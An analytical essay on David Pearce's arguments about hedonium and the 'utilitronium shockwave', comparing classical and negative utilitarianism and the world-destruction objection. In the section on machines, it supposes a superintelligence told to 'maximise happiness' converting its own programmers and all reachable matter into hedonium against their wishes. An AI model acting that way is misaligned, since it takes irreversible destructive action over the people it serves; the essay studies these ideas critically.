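# David Pearce on hedonium, the utilitronium shockwave and the far future of value

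## The classical-utilitarian argument for converting matter into pleasure

David Pearce is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He made the case in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the *David Pearce* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site and wiki for the effective altruism movement. For more than a decade Pearce has also discussed the proposal that a technologically mature civilization should convert all the matter it can reach into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. He thinks this proposal follows from classical utilitarianism, though he does not hold that theory himself.

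The argument rests on classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total pleasure minus total suffering, counting both equally. Hedonic zero, a phrase Pearce takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is the point between them where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Pearce himself is a negative utilitarian, who believes that preventing suffering is what matters ethically.

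Hedonium is matter and energy arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium is its equivalent for suffering. Pearce usually writes "utilitronium" where others write "hedonium". By a "utilitronium shockwave" he means the conversion of all reachable matter into hedonium by self-replicating probes that spread at close to the speed of light.

### Where the words came from

"Utilitronium" is the older word. The wiki of LessWrong (2010), a forum about rationality and AI, had a page on it by 7 June 2010. The editor who created the page remarked that the idea was hard to find with a search engine but had already come up in comments on the site. The word was modeled on "computronium", matter optimized for computing power. Utilitronium is matter optimized for a given agent's utility, so for an agent that wants only paperclips, it is paperclips. The early page suggested that for a classical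 utilitarian it would probably be computronium simulating minds in the highest pleasure a mind can have. A rewrite that July added that for more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter is best. Filling the universe with one substance is therefore attractive only to someone who values very few things.

"Hedonium" refers to the pleasure version. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits the word to the researcher Carl Shulman, who used it in a March 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman (2012) compared two imaginary kinds of computing hardware, one optimized for pleasure per unit of energy and the other for pain. In a reply to the post, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) explains that Shulman expected, by symmetry, that the best possible hardware of each kind would produce equally many units of pleasure or pain per joule.

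### The premises

Pearce makes the argument in continuous prose in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) and *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*. It can be broken down into five premises.

1. Only pleasure and suffering have value or disvalue in themselves.
2. What counts is the total, regardless of who or what does the feeling.
3. An experience counts the same wherever and whenever it happens.
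4. Some arrangement of matter and energy yields more pleasure per unit of resources than any other, and a mature civilization could build it.
5. Self-replicating probes could carry the process to other stars and galaxies.

If all five hold, the best use of any matter, including the matter in living bodies, is to turn it into hedonium.

According to Pearce, nobody drew this conclusion in the nineteenth century because the early utilitarians meant their ethic for legislators, who could change laws and institutions but not the physical basis of experience. He calls the shockwave a disguised implication of the old theory, one that mature biotechnology makes apparent.

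Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilization controls one million units of resources. If it uses them to support happy people living rich lives, each unit yields 5 units of welfare, for a total of 5 million. If it turns them into hedonium, each unit yields 50, for a total of 50 million. A classical utilitarian has to prefer the hedonium, and would have to even if it yielded only 5.1 per unit, because the total would still be higher, at 5.1 million.

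The size of the gap affects how much risk the goal would justify. *Better Futures* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposes a scale for the value of a future, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future has value p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise. If hedonium is the best feasible future in the example, the happy civilization scores 0.1. A one-in-nine chance of hedonium, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guaranteed civilization of happy people. Forethought adds that someone can rank the outcomes this way and still think it wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf. People with moral rules about imposing risk can take that position, but a strict classical utilitarian has no such rules.

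Forethought also explains why the argument depends so heavily on the premise about pleasure. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing: good experiences, getting what you want, and a list of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the three have mostly the same practical implications, because money, health and education help on all of them. Their implications diverge once a civilization can design new kinds of beings. If only experience matters, a future full of achievement and friendship could be a "tremendous waste of resources" that might have run "happiness machines", whereas on an objective-list view the machines would be the waste. Total utilitarianism also values resources roughly in proportion to their amount, so Forethought concludes that on such a view even a mostly great future requires devoting almost all available resources to one very specific use. A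 galaxy of happy people with a few hedonium factories would fall far short of that.

The premise about a best arrangement of matter assumes that pleasure comes in units one can add up, but Knutsson doubts that anyone knows what those units are. He asks the reader to compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, which can't be done until someone defines a unit of each. A leading proposal defines a unit of pleasure as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a subject can detect. That might work for a person reporting mild pleasures in a laboratory, but a machine built to accumulate just noticeable differences might produce a huge number of them without feeling anything we would recognize as great pleasure.

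So the 50 in the example stands for a quantity that nobody has defined. At least part of the argument doesn't depend on a precise definition. Classical utilitarians also need to add up pleasures for everyday decisions, and a rough comparison is enough to say that a blissful mind contains more pleasure than a rock. Precision matters when choosing between a very happy civilization and hedonium, or between two designs for hedonium. Knutsson also points out that hardware optimized for a utilitarian maximizes the sum of pleasure, and the largest sum might consist of a vast number of mild pleasures. The usual picture of a universe in ecstasy is therefore a guess about which design would produce the most pleasure.

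### Time and distance

The technology for a shockwave may be centuries or millennia away, but a classical utilitarian wouldn't ignore it for that reason. Suppose, again for illustration, that we discounted future welfare by 1 percent a year. After a thousand years a unit of welfare would count for less than one 20,000th of a unit today, and the 50 million units from the example would shrink to fewer than 2,500. A happy civilization now would then be worth far more than hedonium later. But a classical utilitarian uses a discount rate of zero, so the 50 million units count in full whenever they arrive.

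Pearce holds that the utilitarian must use a zero discount rate, since a pleasure is no less pleasant for happening later. (In both texts he writes that a rate "indistinguishable from zero" is unacceptable, but his argument requires that any rate distinguishable from zero be unacceptable.) He infers that a classical utilitarian should presumably devote most time and resources to the cosmic goal already. He sets aside "complications of uncertain outcome", but these are large. Even with a zero discount rate, an effort made today may not change what a civilization does in the year 5000, and a utilitarian can reduce the expected payoff for that reason. But with stakes of this size, even a small chance of making a difference can outweigh most present-day goals.

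The stakes are still finite. Pearce imagines von Neumann probes, which build copies of themselves from the material they find, spreading across our galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the local supercluster. Matter beyond that seems to be out of reach, because the accelerating expansion of the universe widens the space between us and the most distant galaxies faster than any probe could cross it. Pearce adds that cosmology is unsettled and this limit might change.

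The expansion of the universe also gives a utilitarian with no discount rate a reason to hurry. Such a utilitarian values later pleasure as much as earlier pleasure, but a later start puts fewer galaxies within reach. Forethought gives another reason. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first wave of the fastest probes could permanently hold almost all the available resources, and whoever sends those probes may decide how the matter is used.

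### The case from ecstasy

Most people find the prospect of hedonium cold. Pearce thinks this is partly because they expect to lose their sense of self. If someone's body became undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would not seem to be theirs. Raising a person's hedonic set-point, the level of mood they tend to return to after good or bad events, provokes less resistance because it seems to leave their memories and values in place.

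Pearce answers with the example of orgasm. "People rarely complain that e.g. orgasmic sexual ecstasy lasts too long", he writes, and they rarely say they regret losing their sense of identity during it. Their behaviour suggests they find it too short and too rare. He then asks the reader to suppose that such bliss could go on indefinitely and be orders of magnitude more intense than the best human orgasm: "would anyone – should anyone – wish such ecstasy to stop?" If not, he thinks it is not so outrageous to regard the history of life on Earth as "mere stepping-stones to cosmic nirvana".

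The ecstasy example is a good argument against the worry that losing the self would spoil the pleasure, since people in ecstasy don't experience the fading of the self as bad. It doesn't show that they would choose ecstasy forever. Everyone who has wanted it to last longer has come back from it with plans and relationships intact, so their behaviour is poor evidence about a permanent state. A lack of complaints also proves little when the mind in question can't form one, as with patients under general anaesthesia. Someone who already believes that only experience has value can reply that a loss nobody feels is no loss, but that reply depends on that belief, which the ecstasy example only makes more vivid.

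Pearce also questions whether the notion of an enduring "metaphysical ego" is coherent, and whether continuity of the self would matter ethically if it were. If no such ego exists, pleasure has no permanent owner, and it becomes harder to say who loses when hedonium replaces people. The same doubt weakens the contrast between hedonium and a raised set-point, since Pearce admits that the self might not really survive that change either. Anyone who rejects hedonium because "it wouldn't be me" may have trouble explaining why a radically happier successor would be. But a person who gives up the metaphysical ego can still care about memories, projects and friendships, which exist with or without such an ego and which hedonium would lack.

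### Shockwave and wireheading

Pearce distinguishes a shockwave from wireheading, though it sounds like wireheading on a large scale. A wirehead stimulates its own reward system directly, with electrodes in the brain or some artificial equivalent, and withdraws from everything else. It has no interest in converting anyone: "A junkie isn't driven to turn the rest of the world into junkies." In a shockwave, an advanced civilization would deliberately design the hedonium and the probes and send them out.

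Selection also affects the two differently. Pearce argues that people who discover heroin or brain stimulation lose the motivation to raise children, so those who resist such rewards outbreed them. He expects the same among superintelligent beings, with those that withdraw into their own pleasure leaving the galaxy to those that don't. This counters the reassuring reply that a civilization devoted to pleasure would keep to itself and leave everyone else alone.

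Someone who wants pleasure only for themselves has a reason to wirehead, but no reason to convert another galaxy. A utilitronium shockwave requires a desire for happiness beyond one's own. Pearce notes that even if every individual seeks happiness, it does not follow that any of them seeks happiness for all, and he offers Genghis Khan as the counterexample. To get from private to universal happiness, he suggests that a sufficiently complete intelligence would understand every being's experience from the inside and weigh all of it impartially. Such a mind might, "conceivably at least", end up doing what classical utilitarianism dictates. That step is speculative, and a prediction that somebody will launch a shockwave depends on it, but the case for an obligation to launch one does not.

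### Who accepts the conclusion

Open advocates are not hard to find, though they tend to write on forums. The post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* calls the shockwave the best outcome intelligent life could bring about, and argues that raising its odds even slightly matters more than almost any other cause. The writer says explicitly that the argument is not an attempt to reduce utilitarianism to absurdity. A commenter on *peterbarnett's shortform*, an EA Forum thread about long-term visions for society, more cautiously favors some planning towards "something like hedonium".

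Others present the same implication as a warning. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, also on the EA Forum, disputes the assumption that utilitarianism will recommend creating as many happy lives as possible. It argues that maximizing pleasure is a different goal, which a civilization with enough technology could pursue while giving up on maximizing happy lives. Forethought keeps its argument conditional throughout: if only experience matters, a future without happiness machines wastes most of its potential value.

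Pearce is among those who report this implication, though he hedges by writing that the classical utilitarian "seems ethically committed" to conversion. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, he considers it an advantage of his own ethic that it obliges no future superintelligence to launch a shockwave. He also believes that digital computers cannot be conscious, and warns that an unconscious superintelligence could fill the world with hedonium or dolorium without understanding what it was doing (Pearce and Joy, 2025).

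## Pearce's reservations about the shockwave

Pearce calls hedonium a "hyper-valuable" state of matter and energy in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, an excerpt from an undated text that the blog Qualia Computing posted in March 2019. His most serious worry is that hedonium would replace everyone.

### An intelligence that abolishes itself

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce wrote that "the most empirically valuable outcome entails the extinction of intelligent life". He asked whether this prospect might "derail superintelligence", and answered only "perhaps". His book chapter *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) goes further. A shockwave would eliminate every existing form of life, and presumably any intelligence not needed to spread hedonium. This suggests to him that a utilitarian superintelligence is "ultimately self-subverting".

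Pearce's position is consistent, despite what that phrase suggests. A vaccination campaign that eradicates a disease is no longer needed, and we call that success. Classical utilitarians value intelligence for the pleasure it brings about, so a mind that converts everything else and then itself loses nothing it cared about. A stronger, practical worry is that if the design is wrong and the finished hedonium feels nothing, nobody will be left to notice. A utilitarian could keep some minds as caretakers, and Pearce's wording allows for that, since only superfluous intelligence has to go. The worry therefore supports caution about the last step more than it counts against the goal.

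Pearce also qualifies his objection about existing life. In the 2020 chapter, he writes that a shockwave "seems out of place" among benign outcomes, but adds that a superintelligence might not share our belief in an enduring self, a belief he himself doubts.

His language has grown harsher over the years, though not steadily. In 2012 he thought it conceivable that an idealized superintelligence must launch a shockwave. In Facebook posts from that year and the next, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce 2013), he presents conversion as something classical utilitarianism mandates. By May 2025, in his interview with Joy (Pearce and Joy), he was speaking of an obligation to "obliterate a blissful super-civilization". Nobody in such a civilization suffers, so destroying it wouldn't rescue anyone, and the only reason to do it is a larger total of happiness.

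In HedWeb's *JANUARY* (2026), a page of his posts, Pearce discusses epileptic seizures that bring ecstasy and remarks that superintelligence "should optimize all accessible matter and energy likewise". Read literally, this is a call for the shockwave, contrary to his earlier reservations. It is probably just enthusiasm, because elsewhere on the page he describes a world of unvarying well-being as "more radical" than what he explores. His claim that classical utilitarianism leads to converting matter and energy into utilitronium has not changed since 2012.

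### Whether pleasure needs a life around it

Someone could accept all of this and still object that what replaces us wouldn't be worth much. The EA Forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues this with a series of cases. One case simulates a man about to propose and his girlfriend saying yes, with that moment running on a loop. This would probably take far fewer resources to produce pleasure than simulating the whole relationship repeatedly.

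Social interaction might also waste computing power. In the online game World of Warcraft, a hundred players who are far apart need only one connection each to the server. If they gather in one place, each player's actions have to reach all the others, which adds 4,950 pairs of players. Simulated people who interact would likewise have to model one another, so the same computing power might yield more pleasure if it simulated people in isolation. At the extreme, the most efficient experience might be that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated across the universe, which the writer would not want.

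A utilitarian might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a life. The post responds by comparing pleasure to GDP. If you would stop maximizing GDP wherever it diverged from welfare, then GDP was never what you fundamentally cared about, even if the two always go together in practice. The same holds for pleasure and lives. This is a good argument against people who call themselves hedonists but recoil from the butterflies, though it has no force against someone who would choose them.

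One commenter, a hedonistic utilitarian, expects the best mental states to be rich experiences in growing, interconnected minds. That may be right, but it is a prediction about efficiency, and the GDP comparison was meant to show that such predictions miss the point. The commenter also promises to think for a long time before making any hedonium, and not to impose a future that others who care about the long term would reject. This is reassuring, but the commenter would keep the promise "even if I was completely certain in my morality", so it can't come from hedonistic utilitarianism alone.

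Another commenter distinguishes "utility fundamentalism", the view that happiness matters in itself, from "welfarism", the view that individuals are what matter fundamentally and happiness matters because it makes their lives better. If welfarism is right, it is hard to see whom a moment of pleasure would benefit if it isn't part of anyone's life.

Pearce could hardly adopt this objection. By the post's own account, if pleasure counts only in beings with beliefs and desires, the pleasure of some animals may not count at all. Pearce draws the line much lower. In 2026 he was quoted on HedWeb describing a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons as "a conscious being like you or me".

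### What hedonium would be

Pearce's second major doubt is that nobody knows what to build, partly because the neuroscience is incomplete. In 2012 he pointed to two "hedonic hotspots" in the mammalian brain, each about a cubic centimetre, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. They generate ecstatic well-being, but the molecular signature of pure bliss in their neurons is unknown. By 2026 he was interested in the dorsal anterior insula. HedWeb quotes a 2022 report in *Annals of Neurology* on doctors who electrically stimulated this region before an operation and evoked an ecstatic aura in a patient who did not have the ecstatic form of epilepsy.

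Pearce then asked a dozen chatbots to outline a program for growing clusters of such nerve cells in the laboratory, for "perpetual ecstatic experience". Mistral's chatbot used the phrase "standalone bliss reactors". If these reactors worked, they would be laboratory-grown hedonium. But the stimulated patient's insula was part of a whole brain, so the case doesn't show whether a cluster of cells in a dish would feel anything.

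Pearce also raises a conceptual problem: even for a classical utilitarian, the best distribution of matter and energy is "very much an open question". He asks whether a few minds the size of Jupiter in sublime states might be preferable to the greatest possible abundance of "micro-bliss". He compares this to the judgment that torturing one vast mind is worse than a trillion separate pinpricks.

Whether a classical utilitarian should prefer one Jupiter-sized mind or many tiny specks of pleasure is an open question, but less so than Pearce suggests. A classical utilitarian multiplies intensity by quantity and picks the larger product. If a Jupiter-sized mind contains 900,000 units of pleasure and the same matter would support a million specks with one unit each, a classical utilitarian would choose the specks. Someone who still prefers the large mind is giving intensity extra weight and is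 no longer a classical utilitarian. So once we had a unit of pleasure, working out which option produces more of it would be an engineering problem.

In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) assumes that each further improvement in the quality of an experience takes more resources than the last. Self-replicating robots built to maximize total welfare would then, he argues, move on from each planet before perfecting it, leaving behind a mix of mediocre experiences.

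A simple model, with an invented formula for effort, shows why. Suppose that filling a planet with experience of intensity *w* takes 1 + *w*² units of effort, where the 1 is for getting there, and that the robots have 1,010 units in total.

- At intensity 10 a planet costs 101 units. The robots can afford 10 planets, for a total welfare of 100.
- At intensity 1 a planet costs 2 units. They can afford 505 planets, for a total welfare of 505.

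The best intensity is the one that takes the least effort per unit of welfare, (1 + *w*²)/*w*, which here is *w* = 1. Any higher intensity wastes effort that could have been used on another planet.

Trammell makes an exception for finite time horizons. Spreading through space then brings diminishing returns, so the robots generally optimize each place more highly. Suppose the model has only 10 planets within reach before time runs out. Settling them at intensity 1 yields a total of 10 and leaves 990 units of effort unused. Using all 1,000 units raises each planet to intensity 10, for a total of 100. Ecstasy is now the better choice, even though the relation between effort and intensity hasn't changed, because the limit is planets rather than effort. A civilization that had settled its last reachable galaxy and still had effort to spare would be in a similar position.

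The argument therefore gives a reason to expect the mild hedonium that Knutsson thought possible, closer to a pleasant afternoon than to endless orgasm, but it doesn't show that a classical utilitarian should leave the universe alone. The outcome depends on how the welfare a mind can experience grows with the computing resources it uses, which nobody has measured. Trammell assumes that welfare grows more slowly than resources. The hedonistic commenter on the EA Forum expects it to grow faster, in which case the Jupiter minds would produce more welfare from the same resources than smaller minds would.

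In 2020, Pearce also suggested that the picture of hedonium as uniform stuff may be "ill-conceived". If it is, hedonium differs less from a civilization of blissful minds, and there is less reason to destroy such a civilization to make hedonium.

### Who would want it

People feel cold toward hedonium partly because they fear losing the self. Pearce goes further in the undated text, saying the prospect "cannot motivate", except perhaps "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser drawn to its simplicity and elegance".

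A comment under the EA Forum post gives a better reason for reluctance than attachment to the self. The commenter learned to enter the jhanas, meditative states that include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure becomes boring, though no less intense, and the commenter feels tempted to do something less pleasant that offers no greater future benefit. This counts against Pearce's suggestion that nobody would want extreme ecstasy to stop. It is only one person's report, and a designer of hedonium could leave out the capacity for boredom. But that would remove the source of the objection, and it isn't obvious that the remaining pleasure is what the person wanted.

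Lack of motivation is a weak argument against the obligation, because people can have duties they feel no desire to fulfill. It is more relevant to whether a shockwave will happen, but even there it is only limited reassurance. The probes copy themselves, so a small group of rare hyper-systematizers with the right technology might be enough to launch one.

### Machines that need no persuading

A launch might not need any human enthusiasts. The 2020 chapter discusses "friendly AI", the project of building a superintelligence that is safe for humans. Pearce widens the term to mean friendly to all sentient beings, and imagines programmers who give such a superintelligence the values "Minimise suffering, maximise happiness!" The superintelligence might draw conclusions the programmers would find repugnant, "at least before their conversion into blissful utilitronium".

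This is plausible, because the instruction is close to a statement of classical utilitarianism. Its two halves don't conflict, since hedonium doesn't suffer and nobody else would be left to suffer. The programmers' mistake would be to write down a value they only partly held. Critics could say that a perpetual cosmic orgasm reduces the theory to absurdity, but Pearce asks whether a superintelligence would respect human ideas of absurdity.

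Pearce then considers a more careful instruction, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a self-improving AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together, on the points where our wishes agree. It aims to avoid imposing one group's values on everyone. Pearce replies that if people are ultimately motivated by pleasure, their idealized wish might be to become hedonium, which would defeat the purpose. He quotes a junkie's warning, "Don't try heroin. It's too good", and suggests that humans may not understand what they are missing.

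This second route to hedonium is much weaker. It depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that every choice is driven by a desire for pleasure or an aversion to suffering. Pearce called that theory "simplistic as it stands" in 2012. Even if it were true, wanting happiness for oneself would still be different from wanting it for everyone. He also doubts that anyone could turn extrapolated volition into a unique set of instructions, since people would disagree about what it implies, with hedonium as one candidate among many, and would need a "meta-CEV" to settle the disagreement.

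### Why the project can wait

Pearce writes in the undated text that, for the foreseeable future, "even strict classical utilitarians" must work for gradients of intelligent bliss, a life of varying but always pleasant moods, instead of raw pleasure. In the 2020 chapter, he similarly suggests that perhaps, on a utilitarian calculation, "Cosmic engineering can wait" and hedonium should for now only fuel the reward pathways of utopian life.

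This reservation is consistent with the same text's claim that work toward a shockwave is mandatory, even if the shockwave is millennia away, as long as the waiting is useful. Hedonium can't do research or build probes, so someone has to remain intelligent until the work is done. Delay puts some galaxies out of reach, but the loss may be small. In the earlier example, a civilization has one million units of resources, which yield 50 million units of welfare as hedonium. If waiting loses a millionth of the resources but raises the chance of a working design from 50 to 60 percent, and a failed design is worth nothing, then acting now has an expected value of 25 million units of welfare and waiting has one of almost 30 million. The civilization could even send its probes ahead to settle each system and wait for a final design.

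Pearce is right that a classical utilitarian today has good reason to want intelligent, happy successors, but that reason lasts only until more research would no longer improve the design of utilitronium. After that, by the same calculation that favored waiting, a classical utilitarian should want to convert matter into utilitronium.

### An island in the hedonium

Pearce suggests a lasting compromise in which the shockwave starts outside the biosphere, or outside whatever region a posthuman civilization occupies. Hedonium would fill everything else within our cosmological horizon, and a "negligible island (or archipelago)" of intelligent minds would go on living in the middle. He calls the arrangement "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective". He thinks most objectors wouldn't care. If asked whether they would mind a rock on the far side of the moon becoming hedonium, people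 would probably shrug.

Keeping the island sacrifices very little pleasure. If the civilization reserves one of its million units for happy people, that unit yields 5 instead of 50, and the total falls from 50 million to 49,999,955, a loss of less than a millionth. A strict maximizer still ranks this outcome lower because it contains less pleasure.

The maximizer might agree to the compromise anyway, to avoid a fight. If resistance succeeded and happy people kept everything, the total would be 5 million, a loss of 45 million. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of 45, the same as the loss from the island, so any greater risk makes the compromise worth accepting.

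The islanders have more reason to hesitate than the moon rock example suggests, because they could be indifferent to one rock and still object to losing every other galaxy, where their descendants might have lived. A bigger reserve would help, but setting aside a tenth of the resources would lose the maximizer 4.5 million units, which is no longer negligible. The bargain also lasts only as long as the islanders pose a threat. Once the hedonium surrounds them and they can't resist, a strict maximizer gains 45 units by converting them too, so they would need probes that can't turn back.

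## Negative utilitarianism and the question of which ethic threatens life more

A negative utilitarian would not convert the islanders, because they have no suffering to prevent. Even so, philosophers usually consider negative utilitarianism the more dangerous theory. A world without life contains no suffering, so anyone who cares only about preventing suffering seems to have a reason to end all life.

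### The world-destruction objection

The best-known argument that negative utilitarianism threatens life comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper had proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Smart imagines a ruler who can destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. The people now alive are certain to suffer somewhat before they die naturally, and destroying them would prevent that, so on Popper's principle it would be the ruler's duty. Smart thinks we would rightly call it wicked, and a classical utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness lost.

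Popper also had principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny, which might forbid the ruler from destroying humanity. Smart replies that we resist even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if humanity were destroyed.

Knutsson reports in *The world destruction argument* (2019) that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the same problem against his own theory in 1955. Toby Ord repeated it in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Häyry still treats it as the traditional rebuttal in *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) and revises negative utilitarianism in response.

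### Pearce's reversal

Pearce suggests that this assessment of the risks is "back-to-front". Once intelligent beings have abolished suffering, a negative utilitarian has no duties left. A classical utilitarian in the same blissful world still has to convert everyone in it into hedonium. A civilization could reduce suffering to zero, but a classical utilitarian can stop only when no reachable matter could yield more pleasure. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), an essay Pearce signed with his initials, calls negative utilitarianism "achievable in full" and says that its positive counterpart can never be wholly fulfilled.

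The reversal works only if the remaining suffering is exactly zero. Knutsson describes a paradise that would contain some mild, brief suffering if it continued. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone there painlessly. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses a related case from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in which either everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick, or one person gets a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering must choose the torture once the population exceeds a trillion.

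In his 2005 essay, Pearce points out that classical utilitarians have a pinprick problem too. If the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one more pinprick would make it right to destroy the world. But that balance would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas a strict negative utilitarian faces the problem in any world that contains a single pinprick. Strict negative utilitarianism therefore remains dangerous to a civilization until it has abolished suffering completely.

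### Killing and replacing everyone

Knutsson supports part of Pearce's case by arguing that traditional utilitarianism, his name for the classical view, can also make it right to kill everyone. In his Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering, and the replacements again have slightly more total well-being. The killing is right under traditional utilitarianism in both cases. Knutsson credits Pearce with the paradise case. A utilitronium shockwave is an example of it, with hedonium as the replacement.

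A traditional utilitarian might reply that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer cases, since the result must be a higher total of well-being. Knutsson answers that in some cases only traditional utilitarianism recommends it. Suppose today's beings have 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and their replacements would have 100 and 40. A traditional utilitarian would kill and replace everyone because the balance would rise from 6 to 60, but a negative utilitarian would refuse because suffering would increase tenfold.

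Another reply makes the replacements sound attractive. The traditional utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and thinks we should let such successors replace us. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind, and that a negative utilitarian could describe the horrors of the future just as vividly. In an appendix he cut from the published paper, Knutsson considers the reply that our intuitions fail because we can't grasp how well off the replacements would be. We can't grasp the full extent of future suffering either, so the reply helps neither side.

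Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killing worse. We accept killing most readily when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal, and not when it merely makes room for extra happiness. The difference is real, but most people are not like the injured animal. They want to go on living, and killing them to spare future beings from suffering is closer to killing bystanders. Knutsson also holds the unusual view that positive well-being doesn't exist, so someone who thinks happiness is good will see a loss in Smart's example that he doesn't.

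His main conclusion, that the world-destruction objection gives us no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, is more modest and easier to accept. But it leaves the two theories roughly level, and Pearce needs more than that to show that classical utilitarianism is the greater threat.

### Ranking four futures

Pearce's claim can be tested on four possible futures, again with invented amounts of pleasure and suffering. One comes from Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child.

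| Future | Pleasure | Suffering | Classical | Strict negative | Lexical negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful civilization | 5 million | 0 | 3rd | tied 1st | 2nd |
| Hedonium everywhere | 50 million | 0 | 1st | tied 1st | 1st |
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 4th | tied 1st | 3rd |
| Vast bliss and one tormented child | 40 million | 100 | 2nd | 4th | 4th |

For a classical utilitarian, the child's torment barely affects total welfare. A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian always prefers the future with less suffering, and considers pleasure only when two futures contain equal suffering.

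In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, Pearce says that negative utilitarians will always "walk away from Omelas", while classical utilitarians will permit even astronomical suffering if the payoff is large enough. The people who walk away in Le Guin's story leave the city standing, but a negative utilitarian ranks an empty universe above the city.

The three-way tie under strict negative utilitarianism supports Pearce's claim that his ethic creates no duty to destroy a blissful civilization. But a strict negative utilitarian would also have no reason to object if classical utilitarians sent probes to convert that civilization painlessly.

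### The tiebreaker

The lexical version causes more trouble for Pearce. In a 2025 conversation, Joy called him a lexical negative utilitarian. Pearce accepted the label, which he said he had learned from Wikipedia, and described happiness as the view's tiebreaker. In the same answer, he called negative utilitarianism "less of a potential x-risk" (existential risk) than classical utilitarianism, because it creates no duty to launch a shockwave.

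Pearce didn't discuss how these statements fit together. If neither the blissful civilization nor the hedonium contains any suffering, the tiebreaker seems to favor the hedonium, which contains more pleasure. A lexical negative utilitarian would then have the same reason as a classical utilitarian to convert everyone into hedonium once suffering ended, though Pearce didn't draw this inference.

Pearce could answer that the conversion itself would cause suffering. Lexical negative utilitarianism would then protect people far better than classical utilitarianism does, because it holds that a single moment of terror outweighs the 45 million extra units of pleasure. But this protection would fail in the future Pearce wants, where unpleasant experience is physiologically impossible, so nobody could dread the arrival of the probes.

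The risk of suffering also matters. Badly designed hedonium might suffer, and suffering might return to the blissful civilization, though Pearce wants "multiple genetic safeguards" against that. If the chance of a fixed amount of suffering were one in a billion with the civilization and one in two billion with hedonium in its place, both strict and lexical negative utilitarians would have to choose conversion, even if the hedonium felt nothing. If the odds were reversed, they would have to refuse. Exact ties would be rare, so the tiebreaker would seldom decide anything. Lexical negative utilitarianism therefore leads less directly to hedonium, but the claim that all duties end with suffering is also weaker, since someone would still have to keep the risk as low as possible.

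A better defense is to deny that the tiebreaker creates a duty. Pearce told Joy that preventing and abolishing experience below hedonic zero "is all that ethically matters". On this reading, more happiness makes a world without suffering better, but nobody is obliged to add it. That preserves Pearce's literal claim that nobody would have to launch a shockwave, but launching one would still be permissible and would still produce the best outcome on the list. Pearce would also have to explain why there is no duty to produce it, since utilitarians normally hold that the right act is the one with the best results. It might be simpler to give up the label. In 2005 he called the less austere versions of negative utilitarianism "intellectually messy".

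### Why Pearce doesn't seek an end to everything

Pearce believes that non-existence would have been better than Darwinian life, meaning life shaped by natural selection and full of suffering. He reports that some negative utilitarians would welcome a "nirvana shockwave", a hypothetical change in the vacuum of space that would painlessly end everything. In *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher* (Sosis and Pearce, 2022), an interview with the philosopher Clifford Sosis, he says that he would, "fancifully", press a button to turn the world off. He also says he wouldn't hesitate to start such a change in the vacuum, "or a utilitronium shockwave", if he got the chance.

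Wanting a utilitronium shockwave is consistent with Pearce's negative utilitarianism, because painlessly converting today's world into hedonium would end suffering as surely as emptying it of life. But this weakens his argument that classical utilitarianism threatens life more. As long as suffering exists, a negative utilitarian has a reason to launch the same shockwave that Pearce counts against classical utilitarians.

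Pearce gives several reasons for not trying to end all life. There is no simple way to do it. Very few people would ever agree to such a plan, so BLTC Research's 2005 essay concludes that a sophisticated negative utilitarian should argue against it. Pearce adds that human extinction would leave wild animals suffering, since only humans or their successors could end that suffering. Knutsson points out that even if all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again.

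These are good reasons, but they would no longer apply if someone found a method that was painless, complete and permanent, as the imaginary button is. The 2005 essay also argues that nobody could carry out such a plan painlessly, since even contemplating it would cause distress. That reason is weaker, because a negative utilitarian compares totals, and the distress would be tiny next to all the suffering still to come.

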